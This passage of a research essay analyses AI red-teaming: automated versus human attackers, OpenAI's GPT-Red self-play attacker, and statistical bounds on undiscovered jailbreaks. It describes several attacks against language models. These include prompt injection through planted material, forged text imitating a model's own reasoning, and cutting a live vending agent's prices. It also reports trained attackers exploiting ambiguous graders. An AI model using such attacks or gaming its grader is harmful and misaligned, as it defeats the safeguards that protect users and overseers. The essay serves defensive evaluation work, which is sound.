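Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, compared people who attacked by hand with people who automated their attacks. Their data come from Crucible, a free platform that their company, Dreadnode, runs. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a secret. In the table, a case is one user trying one challenge, and it counts as solved if the user eventually succeeded.

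| Approach | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Program and by hand | 187 | 63.1% |
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |

Together, the two groups that used programs solved 69.5 per cent of their cases. Mulla and colleagues report that only 5.2 per cent of users automated their attacks, though that figure matches the share of cases that were automated (347 of about 6,630).

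The programs did not simply get easier challenges. If you weight the manual success rate on each challenge by the number of automated cases, the average is still about 48 per cent. But users who automated made many more attempts. The study gives averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The automated figure can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the data. If the manual average is correct, the automated one was about 72, still nine times as many.

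Users also chose whether to automate. Someone who gave up after five messages counted as a manual failure. Anyone who wrote a program had already shown persistence and some technical ability, and might have done better than average by hand too. Self-selection may also explain why users who combined both methods did worse than those who used only a program, since people who were stuck had more reason to switch. Mulla and colleagues nevertheless recommend a combination, with people choosing the approach and programs trying the variations.

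People who succeeded by hand were usually faster than those who automated, with a median time of 1.5 minutes against 11.6. That is a ratio of nearly eight, although the paper reports 5.2. Mulla and colleagues warn that the gap also reflects selection, because few people would write a program for a puzzle they can solve in five minutes. The times therefore don't show how long a person would have needed to solve by hand the challenges that others chose to automate.

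### Better models as attackers

The Crucible users' programs increased the number of attempts, but a language model that writes its own attacks could also improve each attempt. Panfilov and colleagues tested this on more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target. They first removed the attackers' safety training, because models with it tend to refuse to attack other models. Each attacker used up to four methods modelled on human tactics, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 forbidden requests.

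More capable models were better attackers. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. More capable targets were also harder to break, and success fell quickly once the target outscored the attacker. If a is the attacker's exam score and t the target's, both as fractions, the typical success rate s follows

logit(s) = 1.73 × (logit(a) − logit(t)) − 0.79,

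where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x). An attacker that matches its target succeeds on about 31 per cent of requests.

Panfilov and colleagues used this formula to forecast how human attackers will fare, assuming that a person would score 89.8 per cent on the exam. Such a person would succeed on about 64 per cent of requests against a target that scores 80 per cent, but only 11 per cent against one that scores 95 per cent. The forecast treats human skill as fixed, although Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people learn from earlier attacks and write programs.

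Exam scores also predict only roughly how well a target model resists attack. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of how Meta had trained them. In the prompt injection contest with 464 players, Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.31 between a model's score on a science exam and attackers' success. With so few models, the correlation could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, exam scores would explain only about a tenth of the variation in attackers' success, the same share that Davies gave for general ability.

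Panfilov and colleagues also tested whether an attacker needs to judge its own attempts well. They changed the model that scored the attacker's drafts but kept the attacker the same. A better judge helped when only the top-ranked draft counted, but made almost no difference when all 25 did. An attacker that can try every draft therefore has little need to pick the best one, but it can only do this where attempts take few resources and failures don't get it banned.

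A model's exam scores might no longer predict its success as an attacker if it is trained specifically to attack. In 2025, attackers trained against one target often did poorly against newer targets, but OpenAI has since trained an attacker on a much larger scale.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that learns by self-play, in which two sides train against each other.

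1. The system picks a defending model, an ordinary task for it, such as a web search or a coding job, and a harmful goal for the attacker.
2. The attacker may change one piece of material that the defender will read, such as a search result or a file. It tests drafts on the defender and revises them.
3. The attacker submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it if it changes anything that a real attacker could not control.
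4. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one if it resists and still completes its task.
5. Training adjusts both models so that they become more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, where a model learns from rewards.

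### The 84 per cent and the 13 per cent

OpenAI then set GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports success on 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for people. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios.

What the percentages measure is unclear. The announcement presents them as shares of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues call the measure an average attack success rate. These two measures can differ greatly. Players in the contest broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, although only 8.5 per cent of their attempts on it worked.

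The two sides also made different numbers of attempts. GPT-5.1 joined the contest only in its second main wave and received fewer attempts than any other model. The average across all 13 models was about 20,900. Players could choose their targets, so some scenarios may have received little attention, whereas GPT-Red worked on every scenario. Both sides could test drafts first, but players saw only the agent's responses. GPT-Red's tool can also return scores from AI judges and the probability of each word in the defender's reply. These show whether a failed draft came close, much as code coverage guides a fuzzer.

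OpenAI ran its test on an internal replica of the contest, which may not have matched the original. For example, the organisers had turned off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning, and a replica that left it on would have been a different target. GPT-Red had also trained against models closely related to GPT-5.1.

Unequal effort probably explains only part of the gap between GPT-Red and the average player. Suppose the 13 per cent is a share of scenarios. People would then have needed about 13 times as many attempts to reach 84 per cent if all scenarios were equally hard, and more if some were much harder than others. The published comparison doesn't show how GPT-Red would do against the best few players.

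Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may come up with scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not. The result also concerns prompt injection, and GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and images. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that human testers still catch things it misses.

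OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. It gave GPT-Red three harmful goals, such as cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then achieved all three on the real agent. Few outside attackers would have such a close simulation of their target to practise on.

### What practice and training each added

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 without the attack training, which helps separate the sources of GPT-Red's advantage. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human players when it wrote a single attack for each scenario and couldn't test it first. It did much better when it could try drafts on the defender, and GPT-Red, which had the same tool, did better still.

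A general-purpose model could therefore match the average human result without special training. Access to the defender then let models put in more effort by practising their attacks. Attack training made the model more efficient and more persistent. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 at the same number of practice calls, and it also tended to make more calls.

In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues gave a model a fixed number of queries to use either for unrelated attempts or for a series in which it could learn from each reply. The series succeeded more often, especially with a large number of queries. The formula for repeated attempts assumes a fixed chance of success, so it would underestimate an attacker that improves as it goes.

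OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. Both could choose which task to attack next and apply lessons from earlier ones, and OpenAI measured their effort by how much text they generated. GPT-5.5 kept pace on the easier tasks but stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept making progress. OpenAI ran each attacker three times, which is too few to tell whether training let GPT-Red succeed at tasks that were previously impossible for it or raised its chances on them from tiny to moderate.

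### Who found forged reasoning first

OpenAI says that an early version of GPT-Red found a novel class of attack, in which planted text imitates the target model's own reasoning. The Next Web reports that the team said they had never seen this class before. If the attack was new, computing would have produced the kind of originality that people usually regard as the core of expert skill.

However, people were already using attacks of this kind in 2025. Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui entered one in a public red-teaming contest held by OpenAI, and it won, according to Tom's Hardware. Their entry was Durner's favourite at the closing event, which an OpenAI researcher hosted (*Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*). The pair date their attack to late 2025 in a write-up quoted by jmason.ie's *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). It was probably a little older, because MCML's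 *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge*, dated 27 August 2025, already reports another team's ranking.

The players whom GPT-Red later outscored also often used fake reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest's attacks into 27 strategies, and this one had the highest success rate, 4.3 per cent across 13,878 submissions. AI models did most of the sorting, so the category may include cruder attacks than the one OpenAI describes.

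Wallace and colleagues make a narrower claim than the announcement. They write that the attack was "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it, and that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, discovered it too. The announcement gives no date for the discovery. OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning to attack its own browser agent by December 2025, according to its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), so GPT-Red's predecessors may have found the attack at about the same time as the contest players. A predecessor may also have picked up the idea from public text in its training data.

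If GPT-Red made the discovery independently, that shows a program can come up with an idea good enough to win a human contest, which is impressive. It doesn't show that GPT-Red can find flaws that people can't, and a flaw that several searchers find within a few months is probably not very hard to find.

Ye and colleagues also worked out why the attack succeeds, which GPT-Red's rewards don't encourage. They measured how strongly a model mistook planted text for its own reasoning or for a user's instructions, and found that this predicted success in both cases. A developer that can trace many different attacks to one weakness may be able to repair that weakness instead of blocking each attack.

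### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

An attacker rewarded for each success gains little by varying its methods. Suppose one attack works 30 per cent of the time and another, which exploits a different flaw, works 20 per cent of the time. An attacker that uses both equally succeeds 25 per cent of the time and exposes both flaws. Training will push it towards using only the first attack, which raises its success rate to 30 per cent but leaves the second flaw unexposed.

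*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier automated methods usually produced attacks that were either varied or effective, but not both. The paper's method first generates varied goals for the attacker, so that the attacker can't keep returning to the easiest one.

OpenAI had the same problem in early experiments for GPT-Red. Attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different strengths helped, because no single attack worked on all of them. Wallace and colleagues trained one attacker against nine defenders and tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

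They also judged GPT-Red's attacks to be varied, but they based this on reading the attacks and did not count distinct flaws. Some variety can be misleading, because some successful attacks add to the count without exposing a flaw that a developer would want to fix. OpenAI's attackers learned to exploit ambiguous rules, where the automatic grader recorded a violation even though the defender had done nothing clearly wrong. Participants in Anthropic's bounty also exploited its grading system.

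People repeat themselves too, but people in a crowd have different backgrounds. A thousand copies of GPT-Red have the same training and probably the same blind spots, so running more copies is like adding identical searchers in the 25-flaw example, who found far fewer flaws than varied ones. A developer could get some of the crowd's advantage by using attackers built from different models, or by having people suggest ideas. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red follows their suggestions well.

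### Skill that comes from computing

GPT-Red looks highly skilled if you count only the attempts it makes in a test. Much of that skill came from an enormous number of attempts during training, where each rewarded attack made similar ones more likely. Because training turns effort into a higher chance of success, the line between effort and skill depends on whether you count the training attempts.

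People such as Davies's team also gained some of their skill through earlier effort. But a developer can copy a trained model as often as it likes, while each new human expert has to learn the skill.

Whether that training was worth the money depends on how much the developer will use the attacker. In an invented example, if training an attacker costs $5 million and the trained attacker finds successful attacks for $50 each, compared with $300 each for an untrained model, the training pays for itself after 20,000 successes. OpenAI can use that many because it trains its production models on GPT-Red's attacks. A developer that needs only 50 successes would spend $15,000 with the untrained model, so it would have reason to train its own attacker only if that attacker could find flaws the untrained model can't.

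The skill can also lose its value. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, fewer than 4 per cent of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against it in the contest scenarios. GPT-Red was still as capable, but GPT-5.6 had learned from its attacks, much as developers learn from attacks that people publish. To keep GPT-Red's advantage, OpenAI would have to pay for more training, which would make skill a recurring cost, like attempts.

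## What a search that finds nothing shows

When red-teamers stop finding flaws, either few flaws remain or the red-teamers can't find the ones that do. However many attempts a team made, its failures limit how common the remaining flaws can be only if it had the skill to find them. The standard statistics for an empty search account only for a shortage of attempts, so they can badly mislead a developer whose team lacked skill.

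### No failures in 3,000 attempts

If a model's failure rate is p, the chance that n random attempts all find no failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 random attempts without a failure, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent, since a higher rate would produce that result less than one time in 20.

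If 3,000 attempts produce no detected failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent, which still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million such attempts, which would cost $300,000 at a hypothetical 10 cents each. If the judge detects only half of the real failures, the bound from 3,000 attempts doubles to 0.2 per cent.

The bound applies to the average attempt, and testing each request only once can't show whether a few requests always work or many work rarely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Olmo-3-7B gave only its most likely reply, 0.3 per cent of the requests succeeded. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, 17.9 per cent succeeded at least once. For Llama-3.1-8B,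 the share rose from 1.6 to 74 per cent.

### Flaws that turn up only once

The rule of three covers searches that find nothing. More often, a team has found some flaws and the developer wants to know whether further testing would find more. Böhme borrows a method from ecology, treating each test input as a captured animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing, is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of captures. If 12 flaws each turned up exactly once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new flaw is about 12/10,000, or 0.12 per cent. Flaws that turned up more than once don't affect the estimate.

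To see why this works, suppose flaw i has a chance p_i of turning up on each attempt. It turns up exactly once in n attempts with chance

n × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n − 1).

Adding this up over all flaws and dividing by n gives the sum of p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n − 1), which is the chance that an attempt reveals a flaw that n − 1 other attempts missed. Estimating this chance doesn't require knowing how many flaws there are or how common each one is.

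Böhme uses the estimate to ask how likely the next input is to expose a vulnerability when a fuzzer has found none. This is his answer to an old objection from Hamlet and Taylor, who argued that however long a fuzzer runs without finding a vulnerability, nobody can say with any confidence that none exists. If a program has never crashed, its first crash would count as a new species, so the chance of a crash can't exceed the chance of finding a new species. In one test on an image library, Böhme counted each path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was below 1 in a million.

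A fuzzing campaign that finds nothing is therefore evidence only about inputs that the fuzzer can generate. For crashes alone, the rule of three would give a stricter upper bound on the chance that a generated input causes one, about 1 in 40 million after 24 hours. The path count is still a useful warning, because a fuzzer that keeps finding new paths has not finished exploring.

Both bounds also assume that the fuzzer keeps searching in the same way, and this one adapted as it went. The effect shows in Böhme's estimates of the total number of paths, which add

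f₁² / (2 × f₂)

to the number already found, where f₁ is the number of paths seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. In theory this gives a lower bound when some rare species are much rarer than others. The figures at 12 hours imply about 6,370 paths, and those at 24 hours about 5,200. By the end of a week the fuzzer had found 5,392, and the estimated total was 5,408, so the first estimate was too high and the second too low. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests measuring this kind of bias during a campaign by comparing each prediction with what the fuzzer goes on to find.

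The estimate's meaning for a model depends on who makes the attempts. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies it to reports from people testing software before release, where it describes the chance that the next user meets an unseen bug. Applied to a red team's log, it describes only the chance that the team's next attempt finds a new flaw. The estimate also requires a record of every encounter. If a bounty program keeps only the first report of each flaw, every flaw appears once and the estimate is 100 per cent. Even with complete records, the estimate is an upper bound only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, it fell below the true figure 47 per cent of the time.

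An estimate of zero means that every flaw found so far has turned up at least twice. More attempts of the same kind would then probably be a waste, but the developer still doesn't know whether the model has other flaws that the team hasn't thought of a way to find.

### Deciding when to stop

Both methods assume that the developer fixed the number of attempts in advance. Suppose a model fails 0.1 per cent of the time and the developer wants 3,000 clean attempts in a row. A single series has about a 5 per cent chance of being clean. If the developer starts a new series after each failure, without making the model safer, the chance of at least one clean series in ten is 40 per cent.

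*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers an upper bound on the chance that a test will reveal a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. The method works like a gambler betting before each test that it will not reveal a new kind of failure. The odds are fair if the chance of one is exactly u and unfavourable if it is higher. In either case, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. If the stake does grow that much, the developer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a new failure is below u.

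With u at 0.1 per cent, a gambler who bets everything each time reaches 20 times the stake after about 3,000 clean tests, as many as the rule of three requires. But one new failure would lose the gambler 99.9 per cent of the money. Li and colleagues therefore average over many bet sizes and starting points, which lets the gambler recover from a failure but requires more clean tests. On records of real coding-agent sessions, their bounds were tighter than the bounds from a Good-Turing method corrected for repeated checks.

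Li and colleagues let the developer count a failure as new if existing fixes would not have stopped it. This criterion suits jailbreaks better than comparing the wording of prompts. The test inputs must still resemble those the model will receive in use, or differ from them in a way the developer can calculate.

### Two teams and the flaws they share

Capture-recapture estimates how many flaws exist from the overlap between two searches. Suppose Team A finds 20 flaws and Team B finds 15, with 5 in common. Team B found a quarter of Team A's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are 60 in total (20 × 15 / 5). The teams have found 30 between them, so another 30 remain.

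The estimate is very rough because the overlap is so small. Three shared flaws would imply a total of 100, and eight would imply about 38. The overlap also depends on how strictly a grader decides which jailbreaks exploit the same flaw, and that could change the estimate as much as chance could.

A more serious problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the model has 220 flaws, 20 easy and 200 hard. Each team finds half of the easy ones, so they have about 5 of those in common. Team A also finds 10 hard ones and Team B finds 5, with almost no overlap. The totals are again 20 and 15 with about 5 in common, so the estimate is still about 60, although about 190 flaws are still undiscovered. The estimate is too low because half of the flaws Team A found were easy, so Team B found a larger share of them than of the rest.

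The estimate is more accurate when different teams find different flaws easy. In the earlier example with 25 flaws, two identical searchers making 1,000 attempts each would produce an estimate of about 11. If the flaws that were easy or hard for one searcher were unrelated to those for the other, the estimate would be about 25, which is correct. If the teams divide the work so that each avoids the other's area, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high.

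### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failed prompts may have come much closer to working than others, but a developer who records only that they failed can't tell which. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the chance that each prompt produces a harmful reply, then extrapolates to predict the highest chance among a much larger number of prompts.

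Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in a million tries (10^(−6)) and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10^(−4)). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and Jones and colleagues assume that it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in prompts. The best of 10,000 would then work about 0.2 per cent of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 1.7 per cent.

When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent were. The average error across those tests was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. Most of the tests used the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation to work out than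 the chance of any useful answer.

Estimating a small chance that a prompt will produce a harmful reply normally takes thousands of replies. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful reply 100 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. Their method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but it requires access to the model's internal workings.

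Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it a better attack. In one case, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A very low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings. The researchers could still forecast the worst case among prompts they had set aside, but they had split the reworded prompts at random, so most of the "unseen" ones were probably closely related to prompts in the test set.

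Sampling from an unsafe version of a model can fail if that version rarely produces some of the harmful replies that the original gives. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can then collapse even though the sampler finds more failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sampling from the original model and using more of the sampling budget on half-finished replies that seem likely to become harmful. When the team widened the definition of harm, three of the four versions of their method stayed within about 2 per cent of the true rate, while two older methods were about 60 per cent too low.

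On three harmful requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Liu and colleagues' estimates of the failure rate were off by 14 to 26 per cent, compared with 31 to 129 per cent for the older methods. But the model failed in 0.25 to 3.8 per cent of its replies, and at such rates ordinary sampling with the same budget should do about as well. On a small story-writing model, the best version of their method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling for a failure that occurs about once in 80,000 replies.

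All these methods need the sampler to produce some failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods that can work without any. Wu and Hilton ran very small models on random inputs and estimated how often each model would choose a particular next word. The true chances ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. One approach searched for inputs that produced the word, while the other recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to unusual ones. The search was more accurate, and both beat random sampling.

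The second approach matters most when skill limits the search. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but the chance of that output is easy to estimate by treating the scrambled result as random. A similar method for jailbreaks could estimate the risk from flaws that no red-teamer can find, but none exists yet for realistic models and harms.

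Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the small-model tests with a new method. For the rarest words, the search methods often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation tended to overestimate, while the new method's estimates were closer on average but more scattered. Which method did best depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. A developer worried about a catastrophe may reasonably prefer the extrapolation because it errs on the high side.

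### When an attacker has a new idea

Extrapolating from past attempts assumes that future ones will be similar. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Even an ordinary guided search can exceed a forecast. In *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025) predicted how large a difference in resource use a fuzzer would find between two inputs to a password checker. One forecast for 1,000 further inputs was 36 to 50 units, but the fuzzer found a difference of 84. A person who thinks of a new kind of attack can depart much further from past attempts.

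Anthropic's bounties show how badly an unsuccessful search could mislead a developer. Participants made 569,000 attempts on one system without finding a fully detailed universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that puts the chance of finding one below about 1 in 190,000 per attempt, yet experts working outside the bounty found some. The bound may still have been correct for attempts like the participants', if the experts were trying different kinds of attacks.

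Counting people instead of attempts gives a more cautious estimate. One person's attempts tend to share the same few ideas, so 1,000 attempts by one participant are much weaker evidence than one attempt each by 1,000 participants. In Anthropic's earlier bounty, none of the roughly 183 active participants got answers to all ten questions. By the rule of three, up to 1.6 per cent of similar people might succeed with similar time and tools, or 160 in a pool of 10,000. This bound does not cover attackers unlike the people Anthropic invited.

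A developer can partly test the assumption by forecasting from one group's results and then bringing in a second group that hasn't seen the first group's work. If the second group finds far more than the forecast implied, the first group was probably limited by its skill, and its long run of failures is weak evidence that the model is secure. If the forecast holds, the developer has better evidence that the model can resist attackers like these two groups, but not someone with an idea neither group had.

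### Hours to the first jailbreak

Some evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, report how long experts took to find a jailbreak. This reflects the effort an attack takes more directly than a failure rate does, and it accounts for skill because the searchers are experts. But it measures only how quickly one team, with its own tools and past attacks, finds any one flaw that meets the test's criteria.

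A search that finds nothing doesn't show how many flaws a model has. Suppose one model has a single flaw that takes an average of five hours to find, and another has 50 flaws that would each take an average of 250 hours. The expected time to the first jailbreak is five hours for both. Fixing one flaw would secure the first model but add only about six minutes to the expected time for the second.

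A single search time is also a very imprecise estimate of the average. If a team has the same chance of success in every hour, one result of seven hours is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true average of 1.9 to 276 hours. If five independent teams averaged seven hours, the range would narrow to 3.4 to 22 hours. Real searches may vary less, because experts need some time to set up and learn about the model.

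Comparisons between models have the same problem. If two equally robust models were each searched once, the search times would differ by a factor of ten or more in about 18 per cent of cases, and by a factor of 40 or more in about 5 per cent. The Institute's 40-fold gap between two models is therefore hard to explain by luck alone, but a tenfold gap from single searches would be weak evidence that one model is more robust.

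Readers can interpret a search time only if they know who searched and what resources and access they had. Seven hours for two specialists with a large collection of old attacks means something different from seven hours for a newcomer. The evaluator should state the team's experience, the hours per person, the computing budget and the number of attempts. The evaluator should also state whether the team knew how the safeguards worked, could see classifier scores or had protection from account bans.

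The report also needs a stopping rule, fixed beforehand, that defines what counts as a jailbreak and when the team will give up. A team that gives up after 40 hours without a jailbreak has shown, at 95 per cent confidence, only that its average time to find one is above about 13 hours. Leaving out failed searches makes a model look much weaker than it is. If the true average is 20 hours and every team stops after ten, about 39 per cent will succeed, and those that do will take only 4.6 hours on average. Dividing the total hours of all the teams by the number of successes corrects the estimate to about 20 hours.

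## How to divide a red-teaming budget

A developer can spend its next dollar on expert time, rewards for outsiders or computing. It should choose whichever will uncover the most flaws, counting each distinct flaw once and weighting it by the harm it could do. A method's return falls as its easy finds run out, so the developer should shift money to the others until the return on the last dollar is about the same for each. It should compare methods by their return on the next dollar, which can be very different from their average return so far.

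### An example with $100,000

Suppose automated attacks find 10 × log₁₀(x) flaws for x thousand dollars, a curve like the one in fuzzing, and experts find flaws at a steady rate of one per $10,000. Suppose also that all the flaws are equally harmful and the two methods never find the same one. These figures are invented, and the formula for automation makes sense only above $1,000.

The first $10,000 of automation finds ten flaws, and the other $90,000 would find only ten more. After x thousand dollars, another thousand finds about

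10 / (x × ln 10) ≈ 4.34 / x

flaws. This falls to the experts' 0.1 when x is about 43. The best split is therefore about $43,000 for automation, which finds 16.4 flaws, and $57,000 for experts, who find 5.7. The total is 22, compared with 20 for automation alone and 10 for experts alone. At that split, automation has cost about $2,700 per flaw on average and experts $10,000, so a developer who compared averages would wrongly drop the experts.

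The split doesn't need to be exact, because a team that spends anywhere from $20,000 to $80,000 on automation finds at least 21 flaws. The assumptions matter more, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Automation | Experts | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $43,000 | $57,000 | 22 |
| Automated attempts cost a tenth as much | $43,000 | $57,000 | 32 |
| Half of the experts' finds repeat automated ones | $87,000 | $13,000 | 20 |
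| Experts find 0.04 flaws per thousand dollars | $100,000 | $0 | 20 |
| Experts' flaws are three times as harmful | $14,000 | $86,000 | 37 (weighted) |
| The budget is $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | 16 |
| The budget is $1 million | $43,000 | $957,000 | 112 |

Making attempts cheaper yields ten more flaws but leaves the split unchanged, because on a logarithmic curve the price of an attempt doesn't affect how many flaws the next thousand dollars would add. The plan includes no experts once they need more than about $23,000 to find a new flaw. The last row is the least realistic, since it assumes that experts never run out of ideas.

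In practice, the developer has to estimate these rates as it goes, and small trials are unreliable. If experts find one flaw per $10,000 on average, a $10,000 trial will find nothing 37 per cent of the time. Automated attempts give feedback faster. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) applies a similar idea to automated attacks, choosing which ones from a fixed library to try next. Past success rates gave a good starting order, and results from the current target corrected it when the model or its defences had changed.

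The harm weights can matter more than the discovery rates. On Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, each level is several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means four, one jailbreak at level 4 counts as much as 64 at level 1. Weighting by harm doesn't always favour experts, because the scale also includes a score for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that takes months of specialist work scores zero on that measure, since a flaw that hardly anyone can find is less dangerous, at least until somebody publishes it.

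### What people and programs have cost

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent price for expert work. The study tested a defence against prompt injection that converts untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. Seven experienced red-teamers, recruited through a specialist company, worked for 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000, or $139 an hour. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, and 386 of these worked on at least one model, with or without the defence. That is about $7 per strategy and $52 per success.

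The study also used two automated attackers. One trained a small model to write short additions to an attack, and the other had an AI agent draft whole attacks and revise them after seeing the results. The researchers tried every human and automated attack on the same 42 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The table gives the number of pairs broken without the defence.

| Model | People's attacks | People's and programs' attacks together |
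|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 6 |

The paper describes the combined results as shares of 45 pairs, but the percentages for these four models only fit counts out of 42. The programs added 15 pairs on GPT-5.4 mini and none on the two strongest models. With the defence on, they added four pairs on GPT-5.4 mini, one on Haiku and none on the two strongest.

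The programs never searched for attacks against GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. The researchers only tried attacks on them that the programs had developed against weaker models, so the results don't show that only people can break strong models. Zhang and colleagues also don't give a price for the automated attacks, and they report the programs' separate results on different sets of pairs, so we can't tell from the study which method found more per dollar.

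Other automated searches have been cheap. The two runs in *AutoRISE* (2026) cost $116 in total and took about 15 hours, and testing the resulting attacks on another model cost $1 to $3. The experts' $20,000 would pay for both runs more than 170 times, although repeats of the same search would find less and less.

The price per success should include the cost of failed runs. In *AIRTBench* (2025), which tested how well AI models attack other AI systems, successful runs typically cost at most $6.06, while failed ones cost up to $133.35. A spending cap of around $10 per run would probably have kept nearly all the successes and stopped the most expensive failures early.

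Prize money per success isn't comparable with the experts' $52, although it makes contests look cheaper. The contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* offered $171,800 and produced over 62,000 successes, or about $3 each. Dziemian and colleagues offered $40,000 and got 8,648 successes, or about $5 each.

Many of the contest successes repeat each other. Players in the larger contest broke all 22 models in all 44 scenarios. That is 968 combinations, at about $177 each in prizes. If a developer wants only the five broad families of attack from the smaller contest, the price is $8,000 per family.

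Prize money also doesn't account for most of the players' time. If we guess that each of the 1.8 million attempts in the larger contest took one minute, the players spent 30,000 hours. At the experts' rate of $139 an hour, that time would have cost about $4.2 million, or $67 per success. The sponsors don't pay for those hours, but someone has to build the scenarios, run the platform and pay for the models' replies. At a hypothetical 5 cents per attempt, the replies alone would cost $90,000, more than half the prize money.

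*The Attacker Moves Second* also judged human and automated attacks by different standards. Both had to achieve the attacker's goal, but human attacks in the contest also had to let the agent finish the user's task.

### The case for experts

The argument for hiring experts has four premises.

1. Some of the most harmful flaws are out of reach of a cheap search. For example, experts found universal jailbreaks that participants in one of Anthropic's bounties had missed.
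2. Experts find such flaws often enough to justify their fees. At $139 an hour, a flaw that takes 100 hours costs $13,900.
3. No cheaper method would find the same flaws soon.
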